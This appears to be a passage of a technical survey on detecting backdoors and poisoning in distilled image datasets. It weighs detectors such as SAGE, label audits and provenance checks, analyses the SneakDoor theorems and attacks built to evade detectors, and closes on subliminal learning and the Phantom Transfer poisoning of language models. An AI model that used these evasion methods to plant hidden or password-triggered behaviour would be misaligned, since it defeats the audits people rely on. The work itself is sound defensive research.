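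$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The scale $\tau$ determines how strongly the nearest examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

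At $\tau=13$, one of the values Han and colleagues report, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images scores 0.57, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.7 instead, it scores 0.27 and stays. Because the clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, an image has to resemble the poisons considerably more than the clean images for SAGE to remove it.

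Han and colleagues mostly tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image, using poisoned images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and reduced attack success to between 0% and 5%. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the dataset, and a third to a half of those were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of four attacks out of 20.

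Backdoors were harder to remove. SAGE cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoors still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered inputs. Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately varies the poisoned images, or a poisoned sample that someone mistakenly verified as clean, but they discuss both as possible weaknesses.

Verifying 22 images is a larger demand when the distilled set has only 100, because they make up more than a fifth of it. It is also unclear how anyone could verify them. An expert can compare a photograph with what photographs normally look like, but confirming that a distilled image is poisoned would probably require the retraining experiments described above. If all the images of a class carry the payload, that class has no clean examples to verify.

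The idea might work better with whole sets. An auditor could make some distilled sets from clean data and others with known attacks, then check which group a suspect set resembles more. The main constraint would then be computing time rather than a shortage of verified samples. The method would still depend on the unknown attack resembling one the auditor had included, which is SAGE's central assumption in another form.

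### Checking labels and judging by retraining

The attack in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* changes no images. FLIP, an earlier attack, uses trajectory matching from dataset distillation to choose which labels to change, so that a network trained on clean images follows the same training trajectory as a backdoored one. Changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made a model classify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer.

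The study scores each image by how many of its nearest neighbours have a different label, and repeats the test in several feature spaces. For a backdoor that labels dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. Training on the false labels had moved the images' features towards their new class, which hid the mismatch. Features from a network trained on correct labels reached 0.995, so training on labels did not by itself cause the low score.

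A second audit compares each image with the average features of every class to check whether another class fits better than the labelled one. The study evaluates this audit by removing the suspicious images and retraining.

| Backdoor and defence | Images removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
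| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit with class averages removed about 6% of the dataset and did better than SPECTRE, which removed 20%. But the attack still succeeded on about a quarter of triggered inputs in three of the four class pairs tested. Some of the remaining successes for dogs and cats are ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels made the same mistake on 6% of dog images with the trigger.

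Retraining also showed that a method with a better detection score can leave a worse model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959 for dogs and cats, against 0.951 for class averages. But when each method removed the same number of images, attack success was 67% after Confident Learning and 26% after class averages. AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas a filter removes only the images at the top. Which audit works better also depends on the attacker. When the attacker chose flips that would pass the class-average audit, that audit found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%.

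This work may carry over to patch-based distilled sets, whose images look fairly natural and whose soft labels can hide a payload. A user could check whether each label's probabilities fit the image, using a model that neither the maker nor the set has influenced. Soft labels legitimately spread probability over several classes, so the test would have to find probabilities that are too high rather than labels that are wrong. If the maker optimised the pixels, DINOv2 may not recognise the images well enough for this check to work. It was already very good at CIFAR-10 photographs, and the study did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of image.

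Using features from an independent model can also make detection worse. For dogs and cats, switching to DINOv2 lowered the AUROC of activation clustering within the target class from 0.903 to 0.122. Activation clustering relies on the poisoned network having learned to treat triggered images differently, which DINOv2 had not.

### Looking at the images

A person spending two minutes on each image could examine 100 distilled images in less than three and a half hours, but would need almost 1,700 hours for the full CIFAR-10 training set. How much they could find depends on the attack. Salem and colleagues concede that the Camouflager leaves visible artefacts. These might give away a hijacking sample among ordinary photographs, but they are less useful as evidence in a distilled set, where clean images also have artefacts.

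Human inspection is unreliable even for photographs. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators looked at images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered an image's features but kept its label. Poisons should be harder to spot in distilled images, since annotators have no experience of normal ones.

Visual inspection is most likely to help with patch-based sets, where someone might notice part of a digit in a picture of a cat, or a patch from the wrong class. For optimised images, a blind test would be more informative than a search for anything odd. The inspector would try to separate suspect images from clean ones made by the same method. Success would show that the two groups differ visibly, though the difference might come from different settings rather than a payload. Failure would be only weak evidence that the suspect images are clean,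 because a network can respond to patterns that people don't see.

### Provenance and repeated distillation

A record of how a distilled set was made can provide information missing from its pixels. The simplest record is a digital signature, which anyone can check with the maker's public key. Like a checksum, a signature reveals only changes made after release, but it also links the file to its maker, so someone who signs a poisoned set leaves evidence.

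A fuller record would identify the source data, the version of the distillation code, the settings and random seeds, and any teacher model that produced soft labels. Publishing the code lets others check it for extra steps, such as DoorPing's repeated trigger updates. But the maker may have used different code to produce the distilled dataset, so someone has to run the published version and compare the results.

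An exact match would be strong evidence that the published code and data produced the file, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence that they did not, because computations on graphics processors are not always repeatable. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports that two runs of the same training configuration differed when a common speed setting was switched on. Small differences like these can grow over a long optimisation, so an honest maker and an honest checker can get different images.

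The checker can instead test whether the suspect set looks like another run of the same procedure. They make 19 sets from the source data and give all 20 a score chosen in advance, such as how far the average features of any class lie from those in the other sets. If the suspect set came from the same procedure, it would have the highest score one time in 20, so flagging it only when it scores highest gives a false positive rate of 5%. At the 20 minutes per set estimated earlier for distribution matching, making the 19 sets would take a little over six hours. It is unknown how many poisoned sets this comparison would catch, and relax-trigger and InkDrop are both designed to keep the poisoned set close to a clean one.

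Repeated distillation cannot detect a payload that was already in the source data, as in NaiveAttack and simple-trigger, because every rerun may reproduce it. The source data need a separate check, for which Telltale and the other detectors are suited because they were designed for large datasets of this kind. If the source data are clean and the maker added the payload during distillation, those detectors will find nothing, but the reruns may show a difference.

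A user who can do all this could train on one of the new sets instead, so the work makes more sense for a platform that hosts distilled datasets. The platform could check the source data and run the published code once, then sign and distribute its own result. Users would then have to trust the platform instead of the original maker's file.

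## What limits any detector on small, optimised datasets

The failures in the 2023 and 2026 tests were failures of particular detectors, and a better one might avoid them. Several general arguments that no detector can work on a distilled set identify real difficulties, but none rules out detection in every case. These arguments are that the set is too small, that the attacker made all of it, that the poisoned version is provably close to a clean one, and that a payload is just another feature of the data.

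### How large a shift a few images can reveal

The covariance matrix of ten feature vectors has rank nine at most, so with 512 features it shows no variation in at least 503 directions, and the user cannot tell whether a shift in one of them is unusual. Adding ten clean distilled images for comparison raises the rank to at most 18, and using fifty images in each group raises it to at most 98. Hotelling's test, the standard way to compare two averages in several dimensions, has to invert this matrix, so it needs at least 257 images in each group.

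A user can avoid the matrix by measuring only the distance between the two averages. Suppose the user has $n$ suspect images of one class and $n$ clean ones made by the same method. Each image has $d$ independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and the payload shifts every suspect image by $s$ in the same direction. The test statistic is

$$U=\frac{n}{2}\lVert\bar h_{\text{suspect}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

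Without a payload, $U$ averages $d$, and the payload adds $ns^2/2$ to that average. With 512 features, a threshold of 566 gives a 5% false positive rate. For $U$ to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the payload has to add about 85, which gives $s=\sqrt{170/n}$. The table shows the smallest shift that this test would find 80% of the time, in standard deviations of a single feature.

| What the user knows about the shift | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
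|---|---|---|
| Its exact direction | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| That it lies within 20 known features | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, with 512 features to search | 4.1 | 1.8 |

In the earlier t-SNE example, hijacking shifted every image by 3. If the direction is unknown, this test would detect that shift about 40% of the time with ten images per class and almost always with fifty. Checking ten classes separately requires a stricter threshold for each, which raises the values in the last row to 4.9 and 2.2. If a payload shifted all ten classes in the same way, the user could pool the 100 images of the smaller set and detect a shift as small as 1.3.

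Reducing 512 features to 20 helps only if the 20 preserve the shift between poisoned and clean images. Han and colleagues argue that this is hard when the poisons differ only slightly from clean images, because features detailed enough to expose them tend to have many dimensions. The shift may be easier to preserve when the poisons come from a second task that uses quite different images.

The calculation also treats the images as independent, but the optimiser adjusts them together. Distribution matching pulls each class average towards that of the real images, so the averages of two clean runs may be closer than the formula predicts. The test could then detect smaller shifts than those in the table. But two clean runs with different settings may differ by a shift common to all their images, which adding images would not average out. A user would need several clean runs to find out which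 effect is larger.

Shrinking the distilled set weakens the detector more than it weakens some attacks. Going from fifty images per class to ten makes the smallest detectable shift 2.2 times as large. On STL-10, Yang and colleagues found that SneakDoor succeeded 97% to 100% of the time with fifty images per class and 87% to 98% with ten, depending on the distillation method. Clean accuracy fell much more with some methods, for example from 60% to 43% with distribution matching, which gives users another reason to prefer the larger set.

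### When one party made every sample

The guarantees of robust statistics assume that most of the data come from an honest source and an attacker supplies the rest. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, add that these guarantees also require knowing how the honest data are distributed, which nobody can describe precisely for images. In a distilled set, one party may have optimised every sample, so the honest share may be zero.

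A detector that examines only the distilled set cannot give the right verdict for every maker. Suppose a set trains a network to classify both CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. A malicious maker might release it as a CIFAR-10 set, while a researcher who openly wants one model for both tasks might produce exactly the same file. The detector must give both makers the same verdict. The two cases differ in what the maker told the user about the source data, so the user needs some independent knowledge of those data.

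The argument is weaker for a backdoor with one target class. SneakDoor distils only that class from poisoned data, so in a ten-class dataset the other nine classes are clean, and a detector that compares classes still has a clean majority. This comparison is difficult because clean classes also differ from each other. The argument applies fully to hijacking, where every class may carry part of the second task.

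Trusted data can replace the missing majority, provided they are clean. Han and colleagues cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues on five defences that rely on trusted data. All five failed when less than 1% of those data were poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than random selection. Reference images from the maker of the suspect set, or from an unknown website, carry this risk.

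Too little trusted data can also weaken a defence. De-Pois, another method that Han and colleagues describe, assumes that 20% of the training data are verified, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank towards 0.5%, which would be 250 CIFAR-10 images.

### The SneakDoor theorems

Yang and colleagues support SneakDoor's claim to stealth with two theorems. The first concerns the real images of the target class after the attacker has added triggered images from the source class. In slightly different symbols, it bounds the average distance from these images to the clean target class in feature space:

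$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\inf_{z'\in M}\lVert z-z'\rVert\Big]\;\leq\;\varepsilon\,(Kab+r)$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of an image from the mixed class, and $M$ is the smooth surface on which the clean target-class features are assumed to lie. The terms on the right are:

- $\varepsilon$, the poisoned fraction of the mixed class
- $b$, the largest change that the trigger generator may make to any pixel, and $a$, a factor that scales this change before the attacker adds it to the image
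- $K$, the most that the features can move for a given change in the pixels
- $r$, the distance from the source-class image farthest from the target class to the nearest point of that class

Clean images lie on the surface, so their distance from it is zero. A triggered image starts at most $r$ away, and the trigger moves it by at most $Kab$.

The second theorem extends the bound to the distilled images. It concerns the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here is the distance between the average features of a clean distilled class and a poisoned one:

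$$\mathrm{MMD}(S_{\text{clean}},S_{\text{poison}})\;\leq\;\frac{K^2\varepsilon\,(Kab+r)}{\lambda\mu}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty term in the distillation objective, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the penalty curves. A strong penalty keeps the clean and poisoned solutions close together.

Yang and colleagues give no values for these constants, so the bounds could be too large to matter. If the trigger moves features by at most 1, $r$ is 10, and a third of the mixed class is poisoned, the first bound is about 3.7, which leaves room for a shift large enough to detect with fifty images per class. $K$ can also be large for a deep network, where small changes in the pixels can move the features a long way. An upper bound rules out detection only if it is below the smallest difference the detector can find, and they do not make this comparison.

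Another problem with the second theorem is that it requires a strongly curved penalty, which the basic form of distribution matching quoted in the paper lacks. Without the penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and the theorem gives no finite bound. The proof also compares the gradients of the matching objective at two different synthetic sets as though they were taken at the same one. That step would need further conditions, such as a convex objective, which deep features do not generally provide.

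The proof wrongly uses the average distance from triggered images to their nearest clean points to bound the distance between the triggered and clean means. Suppose the clean features are spread evenly from 0 to 10 along a line, and the source images all lie at 10 and hardly move when the attacker adds the trigger. The average nearest-point distance is then almost zero, and so is the first bound, but the clean mean is 5 and the triggered mean is about 10. If a third of the images are triggered, the class mean moves to about 6.7, and a test that compares averages might detect the shift.

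Even if the bound is correct and very small, some tests could still detect a payload. Two groups whose averages differ by 0.1 are easy to tell apart if the values within each group vary by only 0.01. A working backdoor also proves that the poisoned and clean sets differ, because networks trained on them respond differently to triggered inputs. The user has to find that difference without having the trigger.

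The theorems are more useful for describing the attacker's choices. Both bounds shrink when the attacker poisons fewer images or uses a fainter trigger, but these changes also make the attack less successful. On STL-10, reducing the proportion of triggered images to a fifth of its usual value lowered success from at least 97% to between 51% and 88%. Reducing the largest pixel change to a third of its usual value lowered success to between 54% and 78%. The paper's stealth scores compare triggered photographs with their originals, so they do not test the second bound, which is about the distilled images.

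### A payload as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues object to detection more fundamentally, arguing that a poisoned image can also be plausible and correctly labelled. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these data tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they contained a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a detector that removed the pictures of cats in hats might also remove unusual but legitimate photographs.

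An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary network classify it as a tennis ball. Earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes made a network more likely to classify them as deer. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

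Every detector therefore depends on an assumption, even if its designers do not state it. Clustering requires poisoned and clean samples to be separable in latent space. Trigger reconstruction requires the trigger to have some known property, such as small size. Other methods depend on the assumption that poisoned samples do not help a network classify clean ones. That assumption can fail when the poisoned images keep their correct labels.

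Khaddaj and colleagues restore detection by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the average performance of models on images with some feature when exactly $k$ images in the training data have it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense because one more example helps a lot, whereas one more picture containing grass makes little difference. A backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$, since the trigger has no effect on the model when $k$ is zero and controls its output once $k$ is large enough. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have just as much reason to worry about it.

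The resulting detector does not need to know the trigger:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the suspect data.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts how well a model handles it from which other images were in the training subset.
3. Search for groups of images that strongly support each other in these formulas.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in such groups, giving more weight to small groups, then remove the highest-scoring images and retrain.

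The study tested eight backdoors on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76%, and the detector raised it to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the eight cases but clearly worse in one of the others. That defence assumes that poisoned samples do not help with clean ones, so a defence can work without the strongest-feature assumption.

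The assumption failed in one case, when 5% of the dataset was poisoned. Random halves of the data contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's estimated strength was therefore almost zero, and it identified the poisoned images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Using 30% of the data in each subset, instead of half, raised the AUROC to 0.99.

Each experiment required 100,000 models, which is a lot of computation for CIFAR-10. For a distilled set of 100 images, about 1,000 short runs might be enough, because each formula has only 100 unknown weights. Unlike the forensic experiments with random subsets, this method doesn't need a known behaviour to measure. But it identifies a feature only by which images carry it. If all ten cat images carry a trigger, the method can't distinguish the trigger from looking like a cat, so finding that group doesn't show whether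 the images are poisoned.

Knowing the source data makes the question easier to define. A feature that affects models trained on the source is natural, even if an attacker could exploit it, so the features that need explaining are those that affect only models trained on the distilled set. The user still has to find these features, and distillation itself may create some of them, but the hat argument no longer makes detection impossible in principle.

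*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes DAR, an attack that looks for a pattern many clean images already share, such as similar low-frequency content, and changes only the labels of those images. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the same pattern to an input.

The experiments tested knowledge distillation from a teacher model to a student, not dataset distillation. Four conventional backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered inputs in the ImageNet teachers but on less than 1% in students trained with clean images. DAR worked on 95% to 99% of triggered inputs in the students, because the clean images already contained its pattern and so exposed the students to the teacher's response to it. When the students' training images left out the target class, DAR's success rate fell to zero.

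Lee and colleagues describe DAR as resistant to standard defences. Spectral filtering barely reduced attack success, which stayed at 93% or more, and STRIP left it between 38% and 96%. But pruning unusually sensitive channels cut attack success to 0% for one of the two versions of DAR in both networks tested. The reported defences also did not include a check for images whose content disagrees with their labels, even though DAR alters the data in this way.

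DAR has not been tested on distilled datasets, but patch-based sets could face a similar problem. If a poisoned teacher writes the soft labels, natural-looking patches might pass on its backdoor without any change to their pixels. Checking the teacher may not reveal the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones to anyone without a secret key. Even proof that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate the algorithm's random choices. That result concerns attackers who train the model, so it does not directly cover a user who trains their own network on a distilled set.

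### Attacks fitted to the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can design the data to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied this for linear classifiers. Their attacker adds poisoned samples to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor. The defender removes the most unusual samples before training, using one of five scores:

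- distance to the class centre
- distance from the class centre along the line joining the two class centres
- the loss of a model trained on all the data
- the part of a sample that lies outside the main directions of variation
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

Despite these defences, adding only 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Existing attacks that were not designed to evade the defences failed in the same tests, so a detector's success against an ordinary attack is weak evidence of how it will perform against an adaptive one.

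Koh and colleagues placed the poisoned samples close together, which defeats the neighbour score. Against scores that are less sensitive to a few points, they searched for the most harmful samples that still fall below the detector's threshold. The poisoned samples can also have a low loss, which defeats a filter that removes samples the model fits badly.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The maker of a distilled set controls every sample, not just 3%, but may not know which network or detector the user will choose. Keeping that choice secret offers limited protection, because Koh and colleagues designed attacks that could evade a broad range of detectors at once. Deep networks make the attacker's optimisation harder, but InkDrop's results suggest that an attack on distilled data can imitate normal features with little loss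 in its success rate.

Some defences limit the poison's effect instead of trying to find it. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a certified defence by Levine and Feizi that combines many models so that a small number of altered samples cannot change the prediction. Suppose a user splits 100 images into ten groups, trains one model on each and takes a vote. If eight models predict "ship" and two predict "cat", altering two images can change at most two votes, and "ship" still wins by at least six to four. Altering three could produce a tie.

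This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, but it covers only a few altered samples. Even on ordinary datasets, that number is small if the user wants competitive accuracy. In the example, each model would train on ten images, so it would probably perform poorly. A maker who altered all 100 images could influence all ten models, so the vote would provide no guarantee.

The strongest-feature detector is another response, because it targets what makes a backdoor work instead of the appearance of poisoned samples. Han and colleagues use confirmed poisons as examples. They argue that a defender with only clean examples must suspect every departure from normal data, and that a confirmed poison shows which departures matter. Neither method has been tested against an attacker who optimises a whole distilled set to defeat it.

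### Hidden traits in generated text

A related problem appears in ordinary text that a teacher language model writes and a student model trains on. This is not dataset distillation, because nobody optimises a small synthetic set to replace a larger one.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then to continue sequences of numbers. The output does not mention cats. A student model fine-tuned only on these numbers sometimes acquires the preference anyway and names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights. A later study found it in Gemma-3-4B.

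In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers carry information that only a similar network picks up, so reading the text or searching it for words about cats would not reveal the trait. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. If that is right, the risk depends on how the user trains as well as on the data. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the explanation is difficult to check for the GPT models.

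In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a poisoning attack. They report that it works regardless of which model produced the data and which model trains on them, so choosing a student with a different base model would not protect the user. The attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including having another model paraphrase every sample. It could also plant behaviour that appears only after a password is given.

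Draganov and colleagues claim that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison cannot filter it out. The failure of eleven defences is strong evidence against the usual filters, but it does not prove that every filter would fail. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing data checks with audits after training and methods that examine the model's internal workings.
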